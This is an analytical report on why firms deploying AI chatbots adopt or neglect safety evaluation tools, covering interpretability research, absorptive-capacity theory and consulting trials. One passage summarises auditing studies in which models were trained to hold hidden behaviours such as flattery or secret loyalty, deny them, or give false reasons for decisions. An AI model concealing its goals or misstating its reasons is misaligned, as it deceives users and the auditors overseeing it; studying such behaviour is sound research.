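A firm may be unable to run a tool that would suit it. This is usually true of tools that read a model's internals, because suppliers of closed models generally share neither the weights nor the values the model computes as it works. Of the 20 agent teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models. The other three had chosen open models for reasons such as running costs at high volume or rules against sharing sensitive data. Most such teams could use these tools on their main model only by switching to an open one, and few would switch just for a safety tool.

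Evaluations and guardrails that work on text avoid this problem but can raise others. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had agreed not to let customers' data leave the firm, which made outside tools a security problem, especially those whose code nobody could inspect. Running an open-source tool on the firm's own machines helps, but the data still leaves if the tool sends each reply to a rented model for grading. The firm may not need a new agreement if the grading model comes from the supplier that already handles the chatbot's conversations.

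Licences also stop some firms from using existing tools. Another interviewee's team could use only datasets that met its compliance rules, and it sometimes made its own version of a dataset it was not allowed to use. Two more interviewees had not found time to search for existing instruments, so they wrote new ones. Some of these obstacles are firmer than others, and an assessor can tell which by asking who refused permission and when. If nobody has asked the legal department, the licence has not yet stopped the firm from using the tool.

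Whether a tool's delay matters depends on the job. Two practitioners rejected some instruments for live checks on client-facing systems because they were too slow or could not take enough text. Delay is also a problem for a voice agent that has to answer at the speed of conversation. But in Pan and colleagues' survey, 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and a guardrail that adds two seconds would make no difference to them. When a firm objects that a tool would slow it down, a useful follow-up question is how long its users already wait.

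### Explanation tools for simpler models

Many firms use interpretability tools, though mostly on older kinds of models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of firms using AI had some method of explaining it. Feature importance, which ranks a model's inputs by their influence, was used by 72%, and SHAP or a closely related method by 64%. About three quarters of the 118 firms that replied used AI, so the percentages are based on roughly 90 firms. A firm needed to use only one method on one model to be counted.

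These tools suit the systems the firms run. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and works well on tables of figures, made up 32% of their AI uses. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up 17%. A chatbot's inputs are words, and a list of the most influential ones seldom explains why it gave a particular answer, such as promising a refund.

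*Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) draws on case studies in finance, health care, telecommunications and other fields. It reports that teams widely used two explanation tools, SHAP and LIME. LIME explains one decision by fitting a simple model to similar cases. Both tools often gave unstable results on large language models and on data with very many variables. Simple models that people can read directly were steadier and easier for non-specialists to follow, though they sometimes predicted less well. The paper gives no figures for how often any of this happened. Its findings suggest that a bank might sensibly use SHAP on its credit model but not on its chatbot.

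### Tools that read a language model's internals

Other tools for language models include probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal values and returns a label such as "harmful request". A sparse autoencoder rewrites those values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment, in the hope that each will represent one recognisable concept. Sparse autoencoders were among the most popular methods in the field for several years, but when researchers began in 2025 to compare them systematically with methods that need less compute, the autoencoders mostly performed worse.

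*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes built on sparse autoencoder features across many datasets and found no consistent advantage over ordinary methods. On average, the probes did worse than logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, applied to the model's raw internal values. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests disguised by tricks absent from their detectors' training data. Simple probes on the raw values were nearly perfect, and probes on sparse autoencoder features were distinctly worse. The features helped the team notice flaws in its training data, but the team later gave the method lower priority.

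*AxBench* (2025) found that simple methods also beat sparse autoencoders at steering, which means altering a model's internal values to push its output towards some topic. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked much better. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that the test had used badly chosen features. When they picked features with the help of labelled text, sparse autoencoders came close to a form of fine-tuning but still did worse than prompting. They consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair because developers train models to follow instructions. That is a reasonable scientific point, but a deployer has no reason to care, since it can write a prompt for free.

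Finding a fault that nobody has told you about is harder. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and to deny them. An AI investigator using only ordinary chat identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tools, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts, raised this to between 52% and 58%. Tools that read or altered the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but hardly helped on harder ones. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group.

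The small model acting as investigator could fail even when a tool's output contained good evidence. Sometimes it hardly used the tool, and sometimes it could not pick out the evidence or turn it into a guess about the behaviour. Human staff might do better, but a deployer should not assume so.

Internal access might be worth more when a model's account of itself is false. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to follow hidden rules, such as approving a request only if logging is off and the risk score is above 70. When asked for a reason, some models gave the true rule and some gave a false one, while others had no training in giving reasons. An investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the stated reasons were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal method. When they were false or missing, methods that trace how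 much each input affected the decision added three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders again gave no reliable improvement.

Both of those studies planted the behaviour they were looking for. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used behaviour that arose by itself. They gave an AI predictor a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. The predictor did no better with any of three tools that read the model's internals, including sparse autoencoders, than with the conversation alone. The result held for predictors from three companies and after a night of automated attempts to get more out of the tools. Predicting the effect of a prompt change is only a stand-in for the work a firm would want done, but the failure is hard to dismiss because these tools had done well in earlier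 tests with planted behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues obtained the right answers by changing the prompt and running it again, and this method is more useful to a deployer than the tools they tested. In one case, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 replies, so the names had caused the error. A full investigation, with several edits like this, cost about one or two dollars. The method needs no access to a model's internals, and the retailer could use it to learn whether its chatbot promises refunds because a customer mentions being loyal, angry or a lawyer.

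### Two cases in production

However, at least two companies read models' internal values in live products and have reason to be pleased with the results. One is Google, a model developer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the work informed Google's deployment of such probes in Gemini. The probes cost almost nothing extra to run because the model computes the internal values anyway. The best ones roughly matched the accuracy of a separate language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the doubtful 8% of requests on to a language model lowered the error rate further, though with wide margins of uncertainty.

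In the same paper, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them. The redesigned probes did little to stop attackers who kept adapting.

The other case involves a deployer, the Japanese internet company Rakuten, which wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and emails from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, written by the interpretability company Goodfire with Rakuten, describes how they avoided the problem of access by running a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, beside the main one, feeding it the same messages and reading the small model's internals. This works for finding personal data because the data is in the message, whichever model reads it, but it would not explain why the main model behaved as it did.

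Rakuten could not train a filter on real customers' details, so the probes were trained on invented messages and then had to work on real ones. Probes on sparse autoencoder features handled this change better than ordinary probes, contrary to most earlier studies. Goodfire suggests the size of the change and the Japanese text as possible reasons; the advantage disappeared on English text alone. The filter cost a tenth to a five-hundredth as much as language models of similar accuracy.

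Goodfire reports that the small side model scored 51% when simply asked to find personal data and 96% when a probe read its internals. The score combines how much of the personal data a method finds with how many of its alarms are correct. But a small model that hasn't been trained for the task is a weak baseline. An even smaller model that the team had fine-tuned for it matched the probes at marking exactly where each item began and ended, and beat them at finding at least half of each item. Goodfire acknowledges this and argues that once the side model is running, a firm can add more probes for almost nothing. A company with one kind of content to filter would probably do better to fine-tune a model, while one with dozens might prefer probes.

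The Rakuten probes do a narrow job that people can check against labelled examples. The evidence is much weaker for tools meant to show a firm what its model is thinking. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found features that matched a known concept almost perfectly by a common geometric measure, but the sparse autoencoder did not select them when it processed text. It advises using such signals in live systems only to pick cases for closer review, and in addition to an output filter. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends trying simple methods such as prompting and probing first, and moving to more complex ones only when those fail.

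A firm that deploys a closed model is therefore usually right to leave these tools unused. The exception is a firm that has to screen so much text that running a language model on all of it costs too much. Such a firm should compare a probe on a small open model with a fine-tuned classifier, using its own messages, before buying either.

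## Finding out whether staff know enough to use the tool

A firm may leave a tool unused because nobody there knows enough to use it, even if the tool suits the firm's system and runs on its machines. Running a framework such as Inspect takes some programming skill, which many firms can find. Staff also need to judge whether a change in the score means anything, and they may not notice that they lack the knowledge to do so. Cohen and Levinthal argue that the more a firm already knows, the more it can learn from outside. If they are right, the firms with the largest gaps in knowledge are the least able to see them, so asking managers whether their staff have the skills is a poor test.

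### A model of learning from outside

Cohen and Levinthal turned the argument into an equation in 1989, the year before their better-known paper. Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates it and defines the terms:

z = M + γ(θΣM′ + T)

Here z is the knowledge a firm gains in a given period, and M is the research it does itself. ΣM′ is the total research of all other firms in the industry, and θ is the share of it that spills over to outsiders. T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research. γ is the fraction of this outside knowledge, including both the spillover and T, that the firm can absorb. θ and γ lie between 0 and 1.

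In this model, a firm's own research produces knowledge directly and also raises γ, though by less and less as M grows. A firm with a γ of zero learns only from its own work, however much others publish.

For a deployer, M can stand for its own testing and T for public tools and research. Suppose two retailers have access to the same public tools, using invented numbers and an invented unit of knowledge. Other retailers' testing produces 100 units, of which 40% spills over, and public sources supply another 60, so 100 units are available to each of the two.

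| | Own testing (M) | Share absorbed (γ) | Gain from outside | Total gain (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer A | 2 | 0.05 | 5 | 7 |
| Retailer B | 14 | 0.30 | 30 | 44 |

If universities and institutes publish another 100 units, Retailer A gains 5 and Retailer B gains 30, so the gap between them grows from 37 units to 62. In this model, publishing more tools mostly helps the firms that were already good at using them.

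Dreyfus also proposes a formula for γ, 1 − e^(−M/δ), in which δ is the difficulty of the knowledge. The formula fits both retailers if δ is about 39. One more unit of testing would then bring Retailer A about 3.4 units of knowledge: the unit itself plus 2.4 units from outside that it would otherwise have missed. Retailer B would get only about 2.8. The larger gain for the beginner is encouraging, but it depends on the shape of the curve. If a firm needs some minimum of knowledge before it can absorb anything, Retailer A's next unit might bring in almost nothing from outside.

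Lack of knowledge should keep firms from using difficult tools, but not easy ones that need no special expertise. If a firm uses neither an evaluation framework nor a one-click guardrail, lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A deployer might hope to let others do the testing. *The Need for Absorptive Capacity Alleviates the Free-Rider Problem in Knowledge Production* (2026) studies this temptation with a game-theory model and concludes that it weakens when people need some capacity of their own to use what others have found. By that reasoning, a retailer that has never tested a chatbot will get little from a competitor's published test results.

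The 1989 equation leaves out at least two things that matter here. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, object that γ depends only on the firm's own research and not on the amount of outside research. A team that can keep up with ten new tools a year may not keep up with a hundred, so the equation probably overstates Retailer A's gain from the extra publications. Dreyfus objects that the equation treats outside knowledge as if it arrived by itself. In his version, firms have to pay to search for it, and a firm that spends nothing on search learns nothing from other firms, however able its staff are. Such a firm needs someone to point it to the right tool, which is much cheaper than training.

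### Gatekeepers and shared knowledge

A firm's absorptive capacity depends both on what its employees can absorb and on whether that knowledge reaches the people who would act on it. Cohen and Levinthal describe gatekeepers, people who follow developments outside the firm and translate them for their colleagues. At the retailer, a gatekeeper might be an engineer who reads that a new guardrail has a 2% false-alarm rate and tells the customer-service manager that it would block 300 honest customers a day.

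Colleagues still need enough background to understand a gatekeeper's translation. If the manager doesn't know that a stricter setting blocks more good replies as well as more bad ones, the figure of 300 seems like a reason to reject the guardrail altogether.

Cohen and Levinthal also warn against relying on one gatekeeper when a field changes fast and nobody can tell in advance which part of the firm will need a piece of news. They recommend exposing a wider range of staff to developments outside the firm. Both conditions seem to hold for AI testing. If a firm's only AI safety specialist has never met anyone from the legal department, a method for catching bad legal advice does no good, even though the firm may look well equipped on an organisation chart.

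The staff also need overlapping but varied expertise. The engineer knows how to run a test, and an experienced customer-service worker knows that shop assistants sometimes promise refunds they shouldn't. They need enough shared vocabulary to turn that knowledge into a test case, but a team whose members all have the same training might not think of the problem. Cohen and Levinthal warn that a group with too much of its own specialised language can resist outside ideas, and they cite research in which project teams talked less to outsiders the longer they had been together. They approve of the Japanese practice of moving research staff into marketing or manufacturing for several years, because they think brief exposure to another field teaches too little.

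How much a firm learns also depends on whom it learns from. Lane and Lubatkin studied research alliances between drug companies and biotechnology firms in *Relative Absorptive Capacity and Interorganizational Learning* (1998). They argued that one firm learns from another more easily when the two have similar basic knowledge, similar organisation and pay, and similar ideas about what matters commercially. Their measures of these similarities explained learning better than the learning firm's research spending did.

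On this view, γ depends on both the learner and the source. A retailer might learn quickly from another retailer's account of testing a refund chatbot, and slowly from an AI laboratory's papers, which assume that readers train their own models. So before an assessor concludes that staff can't understand a tool, it is worth giving the staff an explanation written by someone in their own line of business.

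### Why firms do not notice the gap

A firm in lockout misses the signals that it should start learning again. Cohen and Levinthal argue that catching up also gets harder the longer the firm waits, because later knowledge builds on earlier knowledge. Even a firm that recognises its mistake may then reasonably decide that it is too late to catch up.

They suggest that expertise also affects a firm's ambitions. Firms with a lot of expertise base their goals on what has become technically possible, while firms with little look for something new only after a failure. An assessor can ask what prompted the firm's recent changes to how it tests its AI. If they all followed complaints or newspaper stories, the firm probably has little expertise.

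Aghion and Jaravel make a similar argument about countries in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*. When a country's absorptive capacity is low enough, they argue, more outside knowledge may not strengthen the private incentive to build that capacity. In Dreyfus's formula, by contrast, more outside knowledge always makes a firm's next unit of research more rewarding. It is an open question which account better describes a retailer with no testing experience, so better public tools alone may not be enough.

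Lockout may be less of a threat with safety tools than it was in the industries Cohen and Levinthal had in mind, such as calculators, where the change from electromechanical to electronic parts drove out several manufacturers. Some early knowledge about AI tools has lost its value; for example, a deployer that ignored sparse autoencoders while they were fashionable missed very little. The knowledge that accumulates is more ordinary, such as how to define a harm so that two people would recognise it, or how much a score varies when nothing has changed. A firm that has never practised these skills will find every new evaluation tool hard to judge.

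### Is it knowledge, or something that goes with it?

The original evidence for absorptive capacity was indirect because it measured what firms spent on research, not what anyone learned. Cohen and Levinthal predicted that firms would do more research of their own where outside knowledge was harder to use, and data on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturers largely supported this. For example, firms spent more on research where universities were an important source of technical knowledge than where equipment suppliers were, whose knowledge is usually closer to what the buyer needs.

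Many later studies used research spending as a measure of absorptive capacity. They typically found that a firm's returns were higher when both it and its rivals did a lot of research, and took this as a sign that the firm was learning from them. Knott (2008), in *R&D/Returns Causality*, pointed out that a firm that does half the research in its industry should have little to learn from rivals that each do a twentieth, yet the effect still appears in the data. One possible reason is that some firms are more capable and get more out of everything, including research.

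If good management explains why some firms use safety tools well, those firms should also be good at unrelated things, such as paying invoices on time, and a course on evaluation should make little difference to a badly run firm. If prior knowledge explains it instead, a well-run firm with no testing experience should do badly at first and improve quickly with teaching.

*Strategic geography* (Balsmeier, Fleming and Lück, 2023) studies learning using 1,621 American patents on which one of several inventors had died between the application and the grant, and at least one co-inventor lived in another town. Each patent was equally public in both places, but in one of them the inventor who could have explained it had died. Inventors at other firms within ten miles of a surviving co-inventor were roughly seven or eight times as likely to cite the patent as those within ten miles of the inventor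 who had died.

Inventors who had already patented in the same field cited the patent more often than those who had not, wherever they lived, and the difference was larger near a living co-inventor. *Microfoundations of Absorptive Capacity as Revealed by Inventor Deaths* (2026), the published version of the study, adds that recent experience helped more than older experience.

This is much better evidence than a correlation with research spending, though a citation is only a rough sign that someone learned something. The deaths changed who was available to teach but didn't change how prepared inventors were to learn. Since experienced inventors may differ from beginners in other ways, the finding about experience is less secure than the one about having an expert nearby. For deployers, the result suggests that a manual may not be enough, even for people with the right background.

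A firm also doesn't always need a long record of its own research. Lim (2000), in *Basic Research, Applied Research, and Innovation in the Semiconductor and Pharmaceutical Industries*, followed the spread of copper wiring in computer chips, a technology IBM had developed over about 30 years. Several chip makers that had done little work on copper shipped products sooner than others that had done more. The faster firms had ties to universities, to the research consortium Sematech and to companies that already had the technology, and could recruit from them. Lim concludes that internal research is most useful for absorbing a whole scientific discipline, and that connections can be enough when a firm needs knowledge of one specific application. Most deployers need only this specific knowledge, because they have to test a chatbot and can leave the theory of language models to others.

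A more general problem is that the concept is loose. Lane, Koka and Pathak (2006), in *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity*, examined 289 papers and concluded that researchers had come to treat an abstraction as a thing, which held the field back. A consultant can easily make the same mistake. Saying that a retailer doesn't use Inspect because it "lacks absorptive capacity" renames the problem without explaining it. To make a useful diagnosis, a consultant should specify which person lacks which piece of knowledge and what that person would do differently with it, in terms that evidence could prove wrong.

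### Staff who had the tools and misread them

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more. The participants tried to find common faults in a machine-learning model, using either SHAP or a type of model that draws a separate curve for each input's contribution. Many trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed, even though data scientists are the people a firm would normally ask for help.

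In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues asked 30 practitioners of varied backgrounds to develop a model, and compared how they worked with and without a fairness toolkit. The toolkits improved some practices and damaged others, depending on the practitioner and their organisation. A toolkit can prompt someone to look at groups they had ignored, but it can also lead them to think that a harm it doesn't measure is not a harm.

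Both studies are dated in one respect, since they covered models that sort or score cases, not chatbots or agents. Deng and colleagues also found that practitioners now know such toolkits better, but familiarity with the tools seems to have grown faster than skill in interpreting their results.

The output of newer tools is still hard to interpret. The AuditBench investigator that failed to use good evidence and the practitioner who did not know when to worry about a score both had working tools, but struggled to interpret the results.

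### Hospitals that build their own models

If prior related knowledge matters, organisations that build models should also be better at testing them. Consistent with this, *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that hospitals that had developed their own predictive models were more likely to report testing models on local data in the 2023 hospital survey. Hospitals with high operating margins and members of multi-hospital systems were also more likely to report such testing.

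Wealth could explain much of the pattern. Hospitals that can afford data scientists can have them both build and test models, while hospitals that can't will do neither. Adjusting for operating margins helps only partly, because a margin is one year's surplus as a share of income. A university hospital can have a small margin and still have a large research staff and decades of clean records.

Another possible explanation is simply that building a predictive model normally includes testing it, usually on past patients' records that the builders set aside. A hospital that builds its own model has therefore almost always evaluated at least one model on local data. It also has no vendor's accuracy figures to rely on instead.

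The three explanations predict different amounts of testing for purchased models. If building models teaches people how to test, hospitals that build some of their own should test their purchased models more thoroughly than equally rich hospitals that only buy. If money is the cause, the equally rich hospitals that only buy should test theirs just as thoroughly. If hospitals test only as part of building a model, those that build should test their own models but not the purchased ones. The survey recorded how many of its models each hospital had evaluated, but not which ones, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. An assessor inside a hospital can distinguish between them in an hour by sorting the test reports into those for home-made models and those for purchased ones.

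Building a model may teach staff how to test one, but it would be an expensive way for a small hospital to learn. Staff could probably learn many of the same lessons by writing 30 test cases for a purchased model.

### Can an AI assistant supply the missing knowledge?

Much of this theory assumes that people do the learning. Today an engineer who has never used Inspect can ask an AI assistant to write the test script, fix the errors and explain the log. If that works well enough, firms no longer need much prior knowledge, and γ should rise for everyone who has an assistant.

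Pedota (2026), in *Minds and Machines*, uses earlier research and interviews with experts at eight firms built around AI to examine how AI affects absorptive capacity in general. Pedota argues that people absorb knowledge by connecting new ideas with old ones, and that AI gives firms a second way to absorb it, by finding patterns in large amounts of data. But to use AI well, firms still need to know how to prepare the data, interpret and adjust the AI's output, and organise work around it. Firms that already have this knowledge get more from AI, and build up more knowledge by using it.

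If Pedota is right, specialists with assistants should stay ahead of beginners with assistants, or even increase their lead. If assistants instead replace expertise, a beginner with an assistant should read a test log about as well as a specialist does, and firms without specialists should soon catch up in their use of evaluations.

Both could be true of different parts of the job. An assistant is likely to help most with the parts that are the same everywhere, such as Python and the layout of a log. Someone has to tell it that the returns policy changed in March, or that the retailer would rather annoy ten customers than expose one customer's address. It may warn that an answer key looks out of date, but somebody at the retailer has to know whether it is.

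### Questions and a practical task

Interviews are the easiest way to start. Interviewers learn more by asking for specifics, since almost anyone can say that the team is comfortable with AI testing.

| Question | An answer that suggests knowledge | An answer that suggests a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Which testing tool have you rejected, and why? | "Its refund cases assume American law" | "They're all too academic" |
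| What result would worry you? | A particular kind of failure, or a number with a reason for it | "Anything below 90%" |
| Who would notice if the test's own answers were wrong? | Someone who deals with customers, by name | "The vendor checks that" |
| How did you hear of the last method you tried? | A person or a publication | Nobody remembers trying one |
| Who reads the results when that person is on holiday? | A second name | Nobody |

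The question about rejected tools is particularly helpful because it distinguishes staff who lack knowledge from those who have informed reasons for rejecting a tool. A team with a specific and correct objection doesn't need training. The last two questions show whether the firm has a gatekeeper and what happens if it doesn't.

Interviews still reward people who talk well, so the assessor should also set a task. For the retailer, it could be a log of 100 test conversations about orders and refunds, run on the current chatbot and on a proposed new version. The current version passes 88 and the new one passes 91. The assessor has arranged the log so that it contains four problems:

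- Ten of the conversations concern faulty goods. The current version fails two of them and the new one fails eight, so the better total hides a serious new fault.
- The grading model has marked one correct reply as wrong.
- One reply counts as a pass only because the answer key uses last year's returns policy.
- Each conversation ran only once, so nobody knows how much the totals would change on a second run.

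The task is for the people who would do the work, not the firm's best engineer. At the retailer, these are the engineer who would run the test and the manager who would decide on the release. They get an hour, the tool's manual and whatever AI assistant they normally use. In that time, they say whether they would release the new version and what they would check first.

Someone who approves the release because 91 is more than 88 can't yet use the tool safely, even if they can run it easily. The change in the faulty-goods cases is the most important thing to find. The engineer may well miss the outdated policy and the manager may miss the single run, so they should work separately at first and then compare notes. If together they find all four, the firm has the varied knowledge it needs and enough overlap to use it. If the manager knew about the policy and the engineer never asked, the problem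 is how they communicate, which a programming course won't fix.

Nobody has validated this exercise, so the assessor should first try it on someone who tests AI systems for a living. If that person misses the faulty-goods problem, the log is too hard to read, and the assessor shouldn't blame staff for missing it too. To learn how much the AI assistant helps, the assessor can prepare two similar logs and have staff read one with the assistant and one without it.

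Someone who knows the tool can spend an hour explaining it to staff who fail, then test them on a new log with different faults. If they do much better, they were missing only a little knowledge and could learn it quickly. If they don't improve, they need longer help, or perhaps a teacher who knows their business better. If staff found the faults the first time but the firm hasn't run the tool for six months, something other than lack of knowledge is stopping it.

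## Bringing in knowledge through advice and training

Staff who fail a practical task like that one need help, which can range from a morning's webinar to months of consulting. Almost nobody has tested which kind of help gets firms to use AI safety tools. But economists have tested ways of spreading other practices that firms did not know about or did not think worthwhile, such as recording defects and saving energy, and they followed some of the firms for about a decade.

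### Free consulting in Indian textile mills

For *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India. The experiment covered 17 firms, with about 300 employees each according to an early policy brief (Bloom 2011). Consultants from a large international company first examined how each plant worked and recommended changes. The comparison plants got no further help. In the treated plants, the consultants stayed another four months to help managers carry out the recommendations.

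Productivity at the treated firms rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years they had opened more plants. The Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps records of trials on business support, reports that quality defects fell by about a third and stock by a sixth, while output rose by 9.4%. These changes were worth about $325,000 a year in extra profit. The researchers paid a reduced rate of $75,000 per treated plant. The consultants put the market price at about $250,000, which the extra profit would have covered in about nine months.

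Bloom and colleagues concluded that the owners had not made these changes earlier mainly because they lacked information. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, calls the evidence on this point speculative in its summary, *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. According to the summary, owners who did not follow common practices, such as recording defects and machine downtime, apparently doubted that these would raise profits. Owners had often never heard of less common practices, such as daily factory meetings. Deployers can be in either position. A retailer that has never heard of local evaluation needs someone to explain it, while one that thinks it is pointless probably needs to see its own chatbot make a mistake in a test.

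Plants that got only the diagnostic typically did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings, formal monitoring or clearly defined roles. Firms need much the same practices to act on safety test results, because someone has to review the results regularly and someone has to be responsible for responding.

For *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms after nine years. The treated plants had dropped about half the practices they had adopted, but the gap in adoption between treated and comparison plants was still 19.7 percentage points, according to a World Bank article on the follow-up, compared with 26 points at first. The gap shrank so little because the comparison plants had also dropped many of the practices they took from the diagnostic.

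Two of the reasons the firms gave most often for dropping a practice were that managers had left and that directors had run short of time. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread from one firm to another. If safety testing spreads in the same way, a retailer that learns to test one chatbot may well test its others, but its competitors will not pick up the method on their own.

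Seventeen firms is a small sample, and the researchers supervised the consultants closely. A government programme would cover far more firms with less able supervision, and few governments would pay $250,000 per firm.

### Group advice in Colombia

The Colombian government wanted to know whether a cheaper version would work. *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting* (Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie, 2020) tested two versions with 159 car-parts makers that averaged 59 employees. Every firm had a two-week diagnostic, which cost about $3,550. The researchers then randomly assigned a third of the firms to receive nothing more, a third to receive individual advice from local consultants, and a third to receive advice in groups of three to eight firms.

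The individual advice began with 100 hours of training, followed by about 100 four-hour visits. In the group version, each firm sent the person responsible for an area such as finance to a meeting room to work with counterparts from the other firms on the same problem. If one firm was already good at something, the group discussed its approach. The consultants could not see the factories from the meeting room, so they asked firms to bring photographs of their changes and visited each plant once a month.

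| | Diagnostic only | Individual advice | Group advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms assigned | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Firms that completed the advice | – | 46 | 36 |
| Consultants' time after the diagnostic | – | 500 hours | 408 hours, shared with the group |
| Cost per firm after the diagnostic | – | $28,950 | $10,500 |
| Firms still reporting employees in September 2024 | 40 | 36 | 47 |

A year after the advice ended, both individual and group advice had raised firms' scores on a list of 141 management practices by 8 to 10 percentage points, about a third of the gain in India. Firms that received only the diagnostic scored 56% on average. Group advice cost roughly a third as much as individual advice, although firms also spent perhaps $1,000 to $2,000 on travel and managers' time. More firms dropped out of the group version, partly because a funding delay postponed the start by more than a year.

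Firms in the same group tended to improve the same practices, but having a member that was already very good at a practice did not lead the others to improve more at it. The researchers take this as a sign that the firms were experimenting together rather than copying the best one.

*Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade* (Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney, 2026) traced the firms through official records. Seven more firms survived with group advice than in the comparison group. If the advice had made no difference, a gap that large would still turn up about 7% of the time. Nearly all the benefit seems to have gone to firms that started out badly managed. In the bottom quarter for management, 92% of firms with group advice survived, compared with 56% of comparison firms.

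Among the 120 firms that also appear in the national manufacturing survey, those given group advice had 55% higher annual sales and 48% higher profits, counting firms that had closed as zero. These estimates are imprecise. The paper's standard errors imply 95% ranges of about 2% to 108% for sales and −5% to 101% for profits. The evidence that management improved is stronger. Government surveys in 2018 and 2020 covered 16 management practices at some of the same firms, and those given group advice followed 6 percentage points more of them than the comparison firms, which followed 36% on average. Individual advice had almost no measurable effect by then, although the difference between the two kinds of advice could be due to chance.

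A cautious conclusion is that group advice worked at least as well as individual advice at a third of the cost. Firms still got more than 400 hours with a consultant, far more than an afternoon workshop on AI testing would provide.

Researchers also visited nine firms that had grown and were exporting. These firms said that practices lasted when they became part of internal systems, especially regular performance figures, and that other practices ended when staff left. Five of the six firms that had been in groups were still in touch with other members. Because the researchers chose successful firms, the interviews cannot show that these habits caused the success, but the role of staff turnover matches the Indian findings.

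Firms rarely buy such advice for themselves, even though it seems to pay well, partly because badly managed firms do not know they are badly managed. On a standard five-point scale for management, independent interviewers gave Colombian manufacturers an average of 2.50, while the managers gave their own firms 3.76. American firms scored 3.32, but their managers rated them 3.57, lower than the Colombian managers rated theirs. A scheme that waits for deployers to ask for help with testing may therefore miss those that need it most. Even the Colombian trial included only firms that had applied.

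Group advice has the additional problem that nobody sells it. The World Bank's *The large and sustained impacts of Group Consulting on firm performance* suggests that firms may fear being grouped with weak companies, and that a government could solve this by forming the groups itself. Deployers might also worry about competitors, since a retailer, for example, would have to show the group where its chatbot fails. The Colombian organisers tried to avoid putting direct competitors together, and a retailer, a hotel chain and an energy supplier could still share a good deal about testing customer-service chatbots.

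### Energy audits, which mostly stop at advice

The US Department of Energy has long sent university engineers into factories, free of charge, to find ways to save energy. The engineers leave a list of recommended projects with the cost and expected annual saving of each, and the factory decides which to carry out. What an outside AI tester normally provides is closer to this than to four months of hands-on consulting.

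*Information programs for technology adoption* (Anderson and Newell, 2004) found that plants adopted about half of the recommended projects. It compared projects that each plant accepted with those the same plant rejected, so differences between well-run and badly run plants could not explain the choices. Plants favoured projects that were cheap and paid back quickly. A percentage cut in the initial cost influenced their decisions 40% more than an equal percentage rise in the annual saving.

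The plants' decisions implied that they required a return of 50% to 100% a year, so a project had to recover its cost within one to two years. An earlier version of the paper (Anderson and Newell 2002) put the typical limit at 15 months. A plant with that limit would reject a $13,000 project that would save $10,000 a year for ten years.

The figure of one half was measured without a comparison group, and it includes some projects that would have gone ahead without an audit. Perkins and Maxwell, in *Energy audit impacts delivering sustained savings*, evaluated another American programme and found higher adoption, above 65%, at sites whose audits were detailed enough to support an investment decision. The extra detail may have persuaded managers, or perhaps only firms that already meant to invest went through such a thorough audit.

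Advice alone is evidently enough for some changes. A factory manager who learns that a new lamp pays for itself in a year can install it without a consultant. The Indian plants that received only advice had more trouble with changes to people's daily work. A deployer can switch on a guardrail after reading a good recommendation, but it will probably need more help to start reviewing 50 conversations a week.

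### When advice and training did little

Standard business courses usually have small effects. Iacovone and colleagues estimate that such courses typically improve practices about half as much as their consulting did, and the courses mostly went to smaller firms. IFC's *Upgrading Businesses for More and Modern Jobs* (2025), a review by the World Bank's arm for private business, concludes that traditional programmes tend to help the very smallest firms survive but have limited effects on jobs. More specialised programmes can improve management and productivity in somewhat larger firms.

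Intensive consulting can fail as well. Colombia, where the car-parts trial took place, ran a second programme to raise productivity and exports among 200 firms in 13 sectors. Before the results came in, Iacovone, McKenzie and Meager (2025), in *Bayesian Impact Evaluation With Informative Priors*, asked academics, policymakers and the firms themselves what they expected. All three groups were too optimistic, and standard methods could not rule out that the programme had no effect. Two of the researchers also evaluated the car-parts trial. The second programme is a reason for caution about proposing consulting for deployers on the strength of the car-parts results.

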